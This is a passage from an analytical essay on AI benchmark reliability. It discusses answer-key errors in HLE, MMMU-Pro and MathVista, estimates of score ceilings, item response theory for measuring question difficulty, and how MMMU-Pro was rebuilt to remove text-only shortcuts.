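Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. The summary gives an overall gain of 7 to 10 points, but for DeepSeek-V3.2 the results table gives 11.5 and the text gives 10.79. Zhai and colleagues list eight models but report results for seven. Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking have identical scores before the changes, both on the whole exam and on the changed questions, which may be a copying mistake. These problems don't alter the general pattern, but differences of a point or less in this table are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

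### HLE-Rolling

The organisers' own plan for dealing with errors is HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam that they can keep correcting and extending. Phan and colleagues describe it as a future project that researchers could switch to once the best models approach the highest score that errors in the original exam allow. The paper already lists contributors to HLE-Rolling among its authors, so work on it had begun by then, and Phan and colleagues have since launched it.

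When an exam is corrected continuously, scores from March and September may refer to different questions, so a comparison is valid only if both models were tested on the same version. The fixed set of 2,500 questions avoids this problem but keeps its known errors. Zhai and colleagues' version started from the fixed set and is separate from HLE-Rolling. A score reported only as "HLE" could therefore come from any of several sets of questions and answers.

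### Answer keys in MMMU-Pro and MathVista

HLE's contributors wrote their own answers, while most of MathVista's answers came from older datasets. Auditors checked the two benchmarks with very different methods, so comparing their error rates may not show which source is more reliable. The best available comparison applies one method to several vision benchmarks.

DatologyAI, a company that selects and cleans training data, checked 33 vision datasets for *DatBench* (2026). It first picked out the questions that all of its 27 small models got wrong. It then gave GPT-5.2 the image, question and official answer for each one, and used the model to check whether the answer was correct and unambiguous and the image clear enough. DatologyAI removed every question that failed.

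The results include MathVista's 1,000 public questions and MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU. They also include ChartQA, one of MathVista's sources, and ChartQAPro, a harder successor with questions written by experts.

| | Questions | Failed by all models | Removed | Removed, % of all questions | Removed, % of those failed by all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 2,500 | 57 | 36 | 1.4 | 63 |
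| MathVista | 1,000 | 59 | 48 | 4.8 | 81 |
| ChartQAPro | 1,948 | 693 | 335 | 17.2 | 48 |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 855 | 420 | 24.3 | 49 |

The expert exams had a far larger share of their questions removed, but that doesn't show that their answer keys are far worse. GPT-5.2 checked only the questions that every model had failed, which was 6% of MathVista and 49% of MMMU-Pro, so it could find errors in a much larger share of MMMU-Pro.

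Among the questions it did examine, the order is reversed. It rejected 81% of those from MathVista and 49% of those from MMMU-Pro, as the formula for faulty questions predicts. At least one of the 27 models usually answers a sound MathVista question correctly, so when all of them fail, a wrong answer in the key is a likely reason. MMMU-Pro has many sound questions that are too hard for small models.

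The removal rates probably include some questions whose answer keys were correct. DatologyAI instructed GPT-5.2 to reject a question when in doubt, because there were plenty of others to keep. It also told GPT-5.2 that no state-of-the-art model had been able to answer the question, although the models in the test were all small. That claim could bias GPT-5.2 toward judging the answer key wrong.

The check will have missed other errors, because a single lucky match was enough to keep a question from being examined. If 27 models guess independently on a question with four options, the chance that none of them matches a wrong key is $0.75^{27}$, or about 1 in 2,400. For some multiple-choice questions, DatologyAI gave credit only if a model chose the official answer under every ordering of the options, which makes lucky matches rarer.

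The figures show that answers can be wrong whether they are copied from an existing dataset or written by an expert, but not which source is more reliable.

The original MMMU has had less scrutiny, partly because outsiders couldn't check the test answers until their release in 2026. Experts reviewed 150 GPT-4V errors for Yue and colleagues and traced about three to annotation mistakes. GPT-4V got 43% of the validation questions wrong, so such mistakes would affect about 1% of all questions. The estimate rests on very few cases and comes from MMMU's own team, but it is far below the 24% that DatologyAI removed from MMMU-Pro. MMMU-Pro excludes questions that text-only models could answer, which may have raised its share of faulty questions, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

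Degtiarev and colleagues looked for possible errors in the answer key of MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions selected from older benchmarks, including MMMU and MathVista. On 134 questions (8.9%), all the models whose answers the software could read chose the same option, and it wasn't the official answer. These cases were most common in questions about fine visual detail (14.4%) and less common in mathematics and reasoning (4.4% to 6.8%). Degtiarev and colleagues treat the 134 questions only as candidates for human review, because models often make the same mistake.

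Pointing reviewers to the most likely errors saves work. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) used statistical patterns in models' answers to select questions from nine benchmarks for experts to check. In the best case, 84% of the selected questions had problems, though this figure doesn't measure how many faulty questions the method missed.

### The highest score a perfect solver could get

Wrong keys put a ceiling on the score of even a perfect solver, one who always gives the correct answer. Let $e$ be the share of faulty questions, and $m$ the chance that a perfect solver's answer to a faulty question matches the key anyway. The ceiling is

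$$C = 1 - e(1 - m)$$

If every faulty question has a plainly wrong key, $m$ is 0. If every faulty question is ambiguous and the key gives one of two defensible answers, a perfect solver might match it half the time, so $m$ would be 0.5. The table gives the ceiling for both cases, assuming each audit's figure is the true share of faulty questions.

| Estimate | Questions covered | Faulty (%) | Ceiling if none match (%) | Ceiling if half match (%) |
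|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues, second audit | All of HLE | 15.4 | 84.6 | 92.3 |
| Phan and colleagues, several reviewers | HLE biology, chemistry and health | 18 | 82 | 91 |
| Phan and colleagues, one dissenter | The same | 25 | 75 | 87.5 |
| FutureHouse | HLE text-only biology and chemistry | 29 | 71 | 85.5 |
| HLE-Verified, changed wording or answer | HLE text-only | 26 | 74 | 87 |
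| HLE-Verified, with all uncertain questions added | HLE, approximate | 54 | 46 | 73 |
| *DatBench* | MMMU-Pro | 24.3 | 75.7 | 87.9 |
| *DatBench* | MathVista, public questions | 4.8 | 95.2 | 97.6 |
| Degtiarev and colleagues | MMStar | 8.9 | 91.1 | 95.6 |
| Gema and colleagues | MMLU | 6.5 | 93.5 | 96.8 |

The estimates for biology and chemistry cover only about 18% of HLE, including medicine. If FutureHouse's 29% is right and every other answer in the key is correct, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 95% on the whole exam. Errors can also cluster within a subject. Gema and colleagues found them in 57% of the MMLU virology questions they analysed, so a model's score on a small subject may depend more on errors in the key than on what the model knows.

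For HLE as a whole, a ceiling between 74% and 92% seems most plausible. The lowest figure in the table, 46%, is right only if every uncertain question is faulty and every repair is justified. The ceiling matters most for the strongest models, since errors in the answer key can distort their ranking as their scores approach it.

High scores can show that an estimated ceiling is too low. In September 2026, the *MMMU Pro* leaderboard from Vals AI, a model-testing company, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 90.64%, Claude Opus 5 at 89.88% and Claude Fable 5 at 89.31%. These scores are well above the 75.7% ceiling that DatologyAI's removals would imply if models could not match any of the official answers to the removed questions.

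If Vals AI used the same 1,730 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 matched the answer key on about 1,568 of them. DatologyAI kept only 1,310 after removing the 420 that GPT-5.2 rejected. Claude Fable 5.1 must therefore have matched the key on at least 258 of the rejected questions, or 61%. With up to ten options per question, guessing can't account for that many.

The most likely explanation is that GPT-5.2 rejected many sound questions, as its instructions encouraged. Some of the other rejected questions may be ambiguous but still have an intended answer that a strong model can infer. Claude Fable 5.1 may also have seen some of the answers in training, so it could match wrong answers in the key that a perfect solver would not give. Unless memorisation played a large part, MMMU-Pro's ceiling is above 90%.

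## Calculating difficulty from models' answers

Once many models have answered the same questions, we can calculate how hard each question was for them without asking people to rate it. The simplest measure is the share of models that got the question wrong. Item response theory (IRT), developed for human exams, places questions and models on a single scale. We can then use that scale to predict how likely a model is to answer a given question correctly.

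### One scale for models and questions

The simplest form of IRT, the one-parameter or Rasch model, gives each test-taker an ability $a$ and each item a difficulty $b$. The probability of a correct answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-b)}}$$

A model's chance of solving an item depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the item's difficulty. A model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of solving an item with a difficulty of 0, a 50% chance if the difficulty is 2, and a 12% chance if it is 4.

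Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues fitted a similar curve but took the difficulties from GPT-4o's ratings. In IRT, abilities and difficulties are both unknown at the start. Software guesses an ability for every model and a difficulty for every item, calculates how probable the observed answers would be, and adjusts the guesses until they fit the answers as well as possible. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty would not change these probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary.

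An item is most informative about a model that has an even chance of solving it. The table compares two models with abilities of 2 and 2.5.

| Difficulty of item | Weaker model (%) | Stronger model (%) | Difference (points) | $P(1-P)$ for weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 98.2 | 98.9 | 0.7 | 0.018 |
| 0 | 88.1 | 92.4 | 4.3 | 0.105 |
| 2 | 50.0 | 62.2 | 12.2 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 11.9 | 18.2 | 6.3 | 0.105 |

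The last column shows each item's Fisher information, which measures how much one answer narrows down the estimate of the model's ability. The standard error of that estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. A hundred items of difficulty 2 would give the weaker model a standard error of 0.2. Reaching the same precision with items of difficulty −2 would take about 1,400 of them.

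Two more parameters make the curve more flexible:

$$P = g + \frac{1-g}{1 + e^{-k(a-b)}}$$

Discrimination, $k$, is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. On an item of difficulty 2, the stronger model's chance is 73% if $k$ is 2 but only 56% if $k$ is 0.5. The weaker model's chance is 50% either way. The other addition, $g$, is the chance of guessing correctly. With four options, the weaker model's chance on the item of difficulty 4 rises from 12% to 34%. Guessing also makes items less informative, because some correct answers are luck. When ability equals difficulty, a four-option item provides 40% less information than an open-ended one.

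The extra parameters don't always improve the fit. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, compared the one-parameter and two-parameter models on 25 benchmarks, using a criterion that penalises extra parameters. The one-parameter model scored better on 21 of them.

The one-parameter model has a property that is easy to overlook. If every model answers every item, an item's estimated difficulty depends only on how many models solved it. With $y_i = 1$ for a correct answer from model $i$ and 0 for a wrong one, the logarithm of the probability of all the answers to an item is

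$$\sum_i y_i a_i - b\sum_i y_i - \sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{a_i - b}\right)$$

Only the middle term includes both the answers and the difficulty, and the answers enter it only as the number correct, regardless of which models gave them.

In *RIDE*, a paper on text-only mathematics, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 35 models answer 2,000 problems and fitted the one-parameter model. Two problems were each solved by 13 models but had estimated difficulties of 0.599 and 0.778, a gap the paper attributes to stronger models having solved the first one. Their formula rules out that explanation, so the gap more likely comes from the 400 simulated test-takers they added to the data, or from approximations in the fitting.

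When every model has answered every item, the one-parameter model ranks the items in the same order as a simple count of correct answers. It is more useful for estimating how far apart items are in difficulty, and for comparing models that answered different items.

### Separating the image from the text

Ordinary IRT gives each item one difficulty, so it can't distinguish a question that requires reading a graph from one that a model can answer from the text alone. *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory* (Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues, 2026) introduces two methods for distinguishing them, M2IRT and M3IRT.

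They give every question to every model in four forms: with image and text, with only the image, with only the text, and with neither, so that the model has little more than the answer options. Let $I$ be 1 if the image is present and 0 if not, and let $T$ do the same for the text. A model's ability and an item's difficulty then depend on the form:

$$a = a_0 + I a_I + T a_T + IT a_X$$

$$b = b_0 - I b_I - T b_T - IT b_X$$

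The last term in each line applies only when image and text are both present. $b_X$ measures how much easier the item becomes when the model can combine the two. Uebayashi and colleagues call it the cross-modal difficulty, a confusing name because the formula subtracts it.

A hypothetical model has a base ability of 0, image and text abilities of 1 each, and a cross-modal ability of 2. Two items each have a base difficulty of 4. For the first item, the image and the text each subtract 0.5 from the difficulty, and their combination subtracts 2. For the second, the text subtracts 3, and the image and the combination subtract nothing.

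| Chance of success (%) | Item that needs both | Item with a text-only shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 2 |
| Image only | 8 | 5 |
| Text only | 8 | 50 |
| Image and text | 95 | 95 |

On an ordinary exam, the two items would look equally hard. The text-only results reveal the shortcut.

M2IRT uses these sums directly, with a discrimination that also depends on the form. M3IRT gives each component its own discrimination. (The printed formula for M3IRT subtracts the image, text and cross-modal abilities, so that a more able model would do worse. This is presumably a misprint.)

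Uebayashi and colleagues tested the methods with 24 vision-language models on MMMU's 900 validation items, 1,000 MathVista items and 1,000 items from SEED-Bench, a general test of image understanding. To simulate a badly made exam, they added poor questions by swapping in images, texts or answer options from other questions. They then left out one model at a time, fitted the methods to the others, and chose a small set of informative questions for the left-out model. They mainly measured the rank correlation between the resulting ranking of models and the ranking on the original benchmark.

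| Using 10% of the questions | MMMU | MathVista | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, M2IRT | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Rank correlation, M3IRT | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Rank correlation, ordinary IRT | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Rank correlation, random choice | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Poor questions chosen by M3IRT (%) | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Poor questions chosen at random (%) | 31 | 29 | 34 |

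M3IRT avoided most of the poor questions on all three benchmarks. Its ranking was clearly better than random selection on MMMU but only slightly better on MathVista, where M2IRT did worse than random selection. Ordinary IRT is a weak baseline, since its correlation on MMMU fell to 0.12 when it could use half of the questions, while random selection reached 0.81.

Uebayashi and colleagues describe the mixture as 50% poor questions, but the true share in this experiment was probably closer to a third. Their random subsets contained 29% to 34% poor questions, and a random subset should contain about the same share as the whole. In a separate test, they varied the share of poor questions and predicted individual answers that the software hadn't seen. The new methods did about as well as ordinary IRT, so splitting difficulty into parts helps with choosing questions but hardly at all with predicting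 answers.

Using the original ranking as the standard is also a problem. The case for M3IRT is that many shortcut questions make existing benchmarks' rankings unreliable, yet a method scores well on the test by reproducing those rankings. On a fourth dataset, the new methods again chose fewer poor questions but ranked the models worse than the alternatives. Uebayashi and colleagues suggest that the dataset was full of low-quality questions, so its original ranking was a bad target. The same could be true, to a lesser degree, of MMMU.

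The printed examples suggest that the cross-modal difficulty values are sensible. One MMMU question with a high value shows a graph of a duck's velocity and asks when the duck stopped moving forward. A question with a low value asks which kind of line gives an impression of calm, as in the ocean or open prairies, and a model can answer "horizontal" without the picture.

The ability estimates are harder to believe. Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, one of the smallest models, ranks first on MMMU but 15th on MathVista. GPT-4.1 ranks eighth on MMMU. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a cross-modal ability of 0 on MMMU and 3.1 on MathVista. Some estimates are at the limits of the permitted range, which suggests that data from 24 models aren't enough to estimate them reliably.

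Cross-modal difficulty for models also has little to do with how much people gain from having both the image and the text. Nine crowd workers answered 200 questions from each benchmark with the image, the text or both. The correlation between $b_X$ and the workers' average gain from having both was 0.35 on SEED-Bench, 0.08 on MMMU and −0.16 on MathVista. The MathVista figure is weak evidence because many of those workers may have been guessing. They scored 23%, compared with 60.3% in MathVista's own human baseline, and did worse with both sources than with one.

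### Comparing human labels with models' results

If human difficulty labels reflect something that also affects models' performance, models should fail more often on the items that people labelled hard. Most tests of this use text-only mathematics.

Li, Xu and colleagues grouped their 2,000 problems by level on a scale from the Art of Problem Solving, a community for competition mathematics. The rank correlation between a group's level and the 35 models' average accuracy on it was −0.52, so accuracy tended to fall as the level rose, but not consistently. This figure and the paper's other correlation measure both fit exactly ten levels. If there were ten, the models did better on the harder level in 11 of the 45 possible pairs, and a correlation this strong would arise by chance about one time in eight.

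The correlation for individual problems is more informative. It was 0.34 between a problem's level and its IRT difficulty, and the same between its level and its plain error rate. The correlation may be lower because the problems came from a collection chosen for being hard, which narrows the range of difficulty. The labels may also not be purely human, since researchers have used language models to apply this scale, and that could have lowered the correlation too.

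In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) estimated the difficulty of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems that people had sorted into five levels. They fitted a two-parameter statistical model to the answers of 140 language models. The median estimated difficulty generally rose with each level, with exceptions such as level 1 in geometry and level 3 in intermediate algebra. The researchers suggest that these exceptions arise because models and people find different things hard. Small samples could also explain them, since 500 problems spread over seven subjects and five levels average about 14 per group.

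Other text-only results vary widely. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.35 and 0.54 between models' error rates and human difficulty on two collections of competition problems. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found little or no positive correlation on most of its datasets, and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the correlations were mostly zero or negative. Some of its human measures describe the type of thinking a question requires, from recall to extended reasoning, which isn't quite the same as how often people get it wrong.

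Such low figures don't have to come from noise in the human data. In *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns* (2019), IRT difficulties from two halves of the same human data correlated at about 0.99. Difficulties from people's answers and from neural networks' answers were also positively correlated, but less strongly.

Nobody seems to have published this test for MMMU's tiers. In the table of scores by tier, accuracy fell from easy to hard for six early models, but averages over thousands of items can fall steadily even if many individual labels are wrong. Uebayashi and colleagues estimated a difficulty for every validation item and released their data, so a proper test is possible.

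The closest multimodal test is the regrading of 1,000 expert-labelled audio questions in *Think Smart, Not Hard*.

| Experts' label | Questions | Easy for models (%) | Medium for models (%) | Hard for models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 258 | 38 | 26 | 36 |
| Medium | 510 | 66 | 18 | 16 |
| Hard | 232 | 40 | 24 | 37 |

Shuffling the experts' labels at random would have produced about 305 matches, more than the actual 273. The models did best on the questions the experts labeled medium, and about equally well on those labeled easy and hard. One answer from each of four models is a crude measure of difficulty, but noise alone wouldn't produce that pattern.

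Difficulty labels match models' accuracy better when they are based on people's actual results or on the structure of the problem. *Bridging the Gap Between Multimodal Foundation Models and World Models* (2025) sorted questions into four levels by how many of three crowd workers had answered them correctly, and models' accuracy generally fell as the levels got harder. In *MM-OptBench*, harder problems have more elements and tighter constraints by design, and all six general-purpose models did worse on each harder tier.

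### FrontierMath's hardest tier

Tiers can also stop separating easy problems from hard ones. FrontierMath, a text-only benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, has four tiers of very difficult mathematics, and tier 4 is intended to be the hardest. In mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Earlier that year, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on tier 4.

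Tier 4 is small, so chance may account for some of this. Three of the four distinct tier 4 scores in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (97.6%, 87.8% and 73.2%) fit a set of 41 problems, with 40, 36 and 30 solved. Each problem would then be worth 2.4 percentage points, and solving 36 of 41 would be compatible with a true success rate from about 75% to 95%. Fable 5 could therefore be noticeably weaker on tier 4 than on the other tiers.

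Item response theory (IRT) can help estimate how much harder tier 4 is for Fable 5. On a one-parameter scale, a model that scores 87% is about 1.9 units above a typical item. If tier 4 were one unit harder, the expected score would be 71%, or 29 of 41 problems, and solving 36 would be unusually lucky. So tier 4 may be somewhat harder for Fable 5, but probably not by a full unit.

The set of problems had also changed. The Decoder labels the tier 4 score "v2", which indicates a revised version, but doesn't explain the revision. Removing faulty problems can raise a score. If a tier had 50 problems and 9 of them had wrong answers in the key, a model that matched the key on 36 of the other 41 and none of the 9 would score 72%. Dropping the 9 would raise this to 88% with no change in the model. A revision could also have made the problems harder, so we can't say whether it raised or lowered the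 scores.

Pooling tiers 1 to 3 hides any differences among them. Fable 5 might have solved nearly all of tier 1 and done worse on tier 3 than on tier 4. The tiers also reflect what mathematicians find hard. A problem that requires knowledge of two distant specialties may be too hard for most mathematicians but easier for a model trained on the literature of both. The scores fit this explanation but don't test it, and they show a departure from the tiers' order of difficulty for only one model.

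### How the mix of difficulties affects a score

In October 2026, Sun and colleagues built a general theory on the fact that a score depends on a benchmark's mix of easy and hard items. They rescale difficulty so that a benchmark's easiest item is at 0 and its hardest at 1. If $s(z)$ is a model's chance of success at difficulty $z$, the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(z_i)$$

They identify two problems. The benchmark may contain a different mix of difficulties from the one we care about, and so shrink or exaggerate the gap between two models. It may also have no items in some range of difficulty, so a model could improve within that range without any change in its score.

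To measure the mismatch, they calculate how far the items would have to move, on average, to be evenly spread:

$$\text{mismatch} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|z_{(i)} - \frac{i - \frac{1}{2}}{n}\right|$$

where $z_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th easiest item. Four items at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1 would have to move to 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, so the mismatch is about 0.24. The largest gap is 0.8.

Ten of the 25 benchmarks had a mismatch of at least 0.1, and eight had a gap of at least 0.1. Sun and colleagues prove that the mismatch sets an upper limit on how much a model's lead can be distorted. If the lead changes at a rate of at most 20 points over the full range of difficulty, MATH-500's mismatch of 0.164 can distort it by at most 3.3 points.

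They also warn that a mismatch can reverse the order of two models. This is possible only if one model is better on easy items and the other on hard items, like the invented Models A and B that tie on MMMU. But the one-parameter model, which Sun and colleagues use to estimate difficulty, doesn't allow this because it gives the test-taker with the higher ability a better chance on every item. Changing the mix of items can shrink that test-taker's lead but never reverse it. Reversals should therefore be rare if the one-parameter model fits as well as their comparison suggests, and common reversals would mean that the difficulty estimates rest on the wrong model.

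Sun and colleagues prove that an even spread of difficulties is the safest default when we don't know where on the scale two models differ, but what counts as even depends on the scale. If a large exam has perfectly even difficulties and we add one item twice as far up the scale as the hardest one, rescaling puts all the old items between 0 and 0.5. That single item, which may just have a wrong answer in the key, raises the mismatch from almost 0 to about 0.25 and the largest gap to 0.5.

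The gaps need a comparison with chance. Even if difficulties are scattered at random over the whole scale, a small benchmark will have large gaps. With the easiest and hardest items fixed at the ends, there are $m = n - 1$ gaps, and the expected size of the largest is

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{m}\right)$$

| Benchmark | Items | Largest gap | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
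| AIME 2024 (math) | 30 | 0.179 | 0.137 |
| AIME 2025 (math) | 30 | 0.158 | 0.137 |
| AIME 2026 (math) | 30 | 0.119 | 0.137 |
| AMC 2023 (math) | 40 | 0.217 | 0.109 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 164 | 0.165 | 0.035 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, five objects (logic) | 250 | 0.128 | 0.024 |

The gaps in the three AIME exams are about as large as expected for their number of questions. Sun and colleagues reply, correctly, that a gap in a small benchmark is still a gap, but adding questions would fix it. HumanEval and the logic test have gaps about five times as large as expected, so their estimated difficulties really are unevenly spread. Part of HumanEval's gap may come from how difficulty was measured. Twelve models answered each question four times, and the one-parameter estimate depends only on how many of the 48 responses were correct, so it can take at most 49 values.

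Sun and colleagues also had a language model rewrite existing questions to fill the gaps, then checked the new versions' difficulty on the same 12 models. Adding three questions to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. A language model can therefore write questions of a chosen difficulty, though that difficulty was measured only on those 12 models.

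The 25 benchmarks don't include MMMU, MathVista or HLE. ScienceQA, which is one of the 25, comes from a multimodal dataset, but most of the 12 models can read only text.

### When the estimates are unreliable

IRT difficulty depends on both the item and the group of models answering it. In principle, any suitable group should give the same order of difficulty, but in practice this is only partly true. *EuraGovExam* (2026), a multimodal benchmark of civil service exams, compared strong, middling and weak models. The order of difficulty stayed largely the same for some groups of tasks, but on other tasks the weak models' accuracy fell sharply.

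Sun and colleagues checked their estimates by leaving out one of the 12 models at a time. The new difficulties had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the originals on every benchmark tested. No single model dominated the results, but each new estimate still used 11 of the original models. Replacing all 12 with frontier models would be a harder test. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* found that models outside the original group also did worse on the items with higher estimated difficulty, which offers some reassurance.

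IRT assumes that once we know a model's ability and an item's difficulty, other models' answers don't help predict whether the model will solve the item. Related models break this assumption because they share mistakes. If 24 independent models each have an even chance of solving an item, the standard error of its difficulty is about 0.41. If the 24 are really eight groups of three near-identical models, it is about 0.71, but the software will still report 0.41. Fourteen of the 24 models in the M3IRT experiments came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

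Difficulty is hardest to estimate for items that every model passes or every model fails. If no model solves an item, raising its estimated difficulty always makes the observed answers more probable, so no finite value fits best. Researchers can add a prior assumption, such as a bell curve of plausible difficulties, but the estimate then depends heavily on that assumption. Such items can also prevent the software from converging. Qu and colleagues tried a standard IRT program on six sets of answers from 2,211 models, and it failed to converge on four. They developed a faster method that handled all six, but no method can use models' answers to rank the difficulty of items that every model failed.

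This limits how useful IRT could have been for HLE at launch. The models in the entry test had failed nearly every question by design, so their answers couldn't separate the hard questions from the impossible ones. Answers from later models can be used to rank the questions that some of them solve, but not the ones that every model still fails.

A question can also seem difficult because its answer key is wrong. Strong models may then match the key less often than weak models that guess, so the question's discrimination should be negative. Qu and colleagues and Uebayashi and colleagues both require discrimination to be zero or higher, which hides this warning sign. The one-parameter model has no separate discrimination parameter for each question, so a question with a wrong key can receive the same difficulty as one at the edge of human knowledge.

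## Making old questions harder: MMMU-Pro

Statistics on models' answers can help identify weak questions, but somebody still has to repair or replace them. MMMU's best-known weakness was that models could answer some questions without the image. The MMMU team built MMMU-Pro in 2024 to fix this and to make guessing less effective. Because it reuses MMMU's questions, it also shows how far scores can fall when the subject matter stays the same.

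### Right answers without the picture

In *MMMU-Pro*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) print two questions that Llama-3-70B, a model that can't read images, answered correctly. One shows a political cartoon and asks which group gave the Grange its strongest support. The Grange was a farmers' organisation, so anyone who knows this will choose "Western farmers" without seeing the cartoon. The other asks for the five labelled stages of a virus infecting a bacterium. The picture is necessary in principle, because the labels could be in any order, but the model correctly guessed that they followed the usual biological sequence.

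Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, found that GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice validation questions without the images. To test whether patterns in the questions explained this result, they trained a small language model on the text of four fifths of the questions and tested it on the rest. Depending on the measure, training lowered the small model's score by 0.7 points or raised it by 5.4. On two benchmarks whose questions came from templates, the same training raised scores by 13 and 18 points. They concluded that GPT-4o's success on MMMU came mostly from knowledge it already had.

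### How the team rebuilt the exam

Yue, Zheng and colleagues began by giving the questions, without images, to four language models: Llama-3-70B, Qwen2-72B, Yi-1.5-34B and Mixtral-8x22B. Each model tried each question ten times and had to answer even if it responded that the image was necessary. A model counted as able to solve a question if it answered correctly more than five times. The team discarded every question that at least three of the four models could solve, then randomly selected 1,800 of the rest, 60 per subject.

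Repeating each question makes this filter less vulnerable to luck than HLE's entry test. A model that guesses at random among four options has only a 2% chance of being right in six or more of ten attempts. The filter is lenient in one way, though, because it keeps questions that two of the models always get right.

Next, the team raised the number of options from four to ten. GPT-4o wrote the new wrong options, and Claude 3.5 removed irrelevant or illogical ones. A human reviewer then checked and corrected the options for each question, and two more experts checked the result. The experts also dropped 70 questions that had no clear connection to their images, which left 1,730. Some questions still have fewer than ten options, so random guessing scores 12.8% instead of 10%.

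In the last step, human annotators displayed each question on a simulated screen, varying the background, font and text size, and took a screenshot or photograph of it. In this "vision" version, the model receives the question, options and original picture in a single image, with no typed question. The 1,730 questions in two formats make 3,460 prompts, and the official score is the average of the scores on the two formats.

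Some scores reported as MMMU-Pro don't follow that definition. The *MMMU-Pro* page in the documentation for EvalScope, an open-source testing tool, lists the four-option version as the default. GPT-4o scored 64.7% on that version, but its official MMMU-Pro score was 51.9%.

### Where the lost points went

The 22 models that the team tested in 2024 scored 16.8 to 26.9 points lower on MMMU-Pro than on MMMU's validation set. Those scores are now dated, but the team also published results for the intermediate versions of the benchmark, which help separate the causes of the drop.

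| Accuracy (%) | MMMU validation | Filtered, 4 options | 10 options | 10 options, vision | Official score | Total fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.1 | 64.7 | 54.0 | 49.7 | 51.9 | 17.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.3 | 63.7 | 55.0 | 48.0 | 51.5 | 16.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 56.8 | 52.3 | 38.0 | 24.0 | 31.0 | 25.8 |
| VILA-1.5-40B | 51.9 | 46.8 | 35.9 | 14.1 | 25.0 | 26.9 |
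| Average of 22 models | 53.1 | 47.8 | 35.8 | 27.3 | 31.6 | 21.5 |

Scores fell by an average of 5.3 points after the filter and by another 12.0 with the extra options. The vision format lowered scores by a further 8.5 points, but only half of that drop counts towards the official score. The filter may not account for all of the 5.3 points, because only 577 of the 1,730 questions come from the validation set, which also contains some open questions.

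Much of the 12-point fall is simple arithmetic. Rearranging the earlier correction for guessing gives the score of a model that knows a share $k$ of the answers and chooses among $m$ options:

$$S = k + \frac{1-k}{m}$$

A model that can answer 60% of the questions and guesses randomly on the rest scores 70% with four options and 64% with ten, because fewer of its guesses are correct. A model that can answer 20% drops from 40% to 28%. The gap between the two grows from 30 points to 36, so extra options also separate models slightly better.

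We can use the formula to estimate how much of the fall came from less successful guessing. Random choice scores 24.9% on the four-option version, so GPT-4o's 64.7% implies that it could answer about 53% of the questions without guessing. With the extra options it should have scored 59%, but it scored 54%. Less successful guessing explains about 6 of the 11 points it lost. On average across all 22 models, it explains 8.4 of the 12 points lost.

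The other points were probably lost when models chose a new option on questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. Partial knowledge also becomes less useful. A student who can rule out two of four options has a 50% chance of guessing correctly, but ruling out the same two of ten leaves a 12.5% chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 8.7 points in this step, fewer than any other model. That may reflect its ability, or it may have had an advantage because Claude 3.5 had screened the options.

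The vision version has the same questions and options as the typed version, so its lower scores are due to format. GPT-4o lost only 4.3 points, while VILA-1.5-40B lost 21.8 and ended up near chance. Misread text doesn't seem to be the main reason. LLaVA-OneVision-72B and InternVL2-Llama3-76B both transcribed the questions with about 88% similarity to the original text, but scored 24.0% and 38.0%. Telling GPT-4o to transcribe the question before solving it changed its score by only 0.3 points.

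The wording of the prompt mattered far more for some models. On the art and design questions in the vision version, LLaVA-OneVision-72B got 37.5% when told to answer directly and 20.4% when told to reason step by step, although its knowledge of art was the same in both cases.

### Shortcuts that survived

Yue, Zheng and colleagues use a printed example to show how extra options expose lucky answers. The question asks for the minimum diameter of a copper bar that must withstand a twisting force. The original options were 35.7, 45.7 and 55.7 mm, and GPT-4o chose the correct answer, 35.7 mm, despite a faulty calculation. With nine options, it calculated 55.68 mm and chose 55.7 mm.

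But the text of the question contains every number needed to solve it: a torque $T$ of 250 N·m, a length $L$ of 1.25 m, a shear modulus $G$ of 45 GPa and a maximum twist $\phi$ of 2.5°, or 0.0436 radians. The standard formula gives

$$d = \left(\frac{32TL}{\pi G\phi}\right)^{1/4} \approx 35.7\ \text{mm}$$

The question also sets a stress limit, which requires only 34.9 mm. An engineer could therefore solve the question without the picture. It passed the filter because too few of the four language models solved it reliably in 2024, but a stronger text-only model would.

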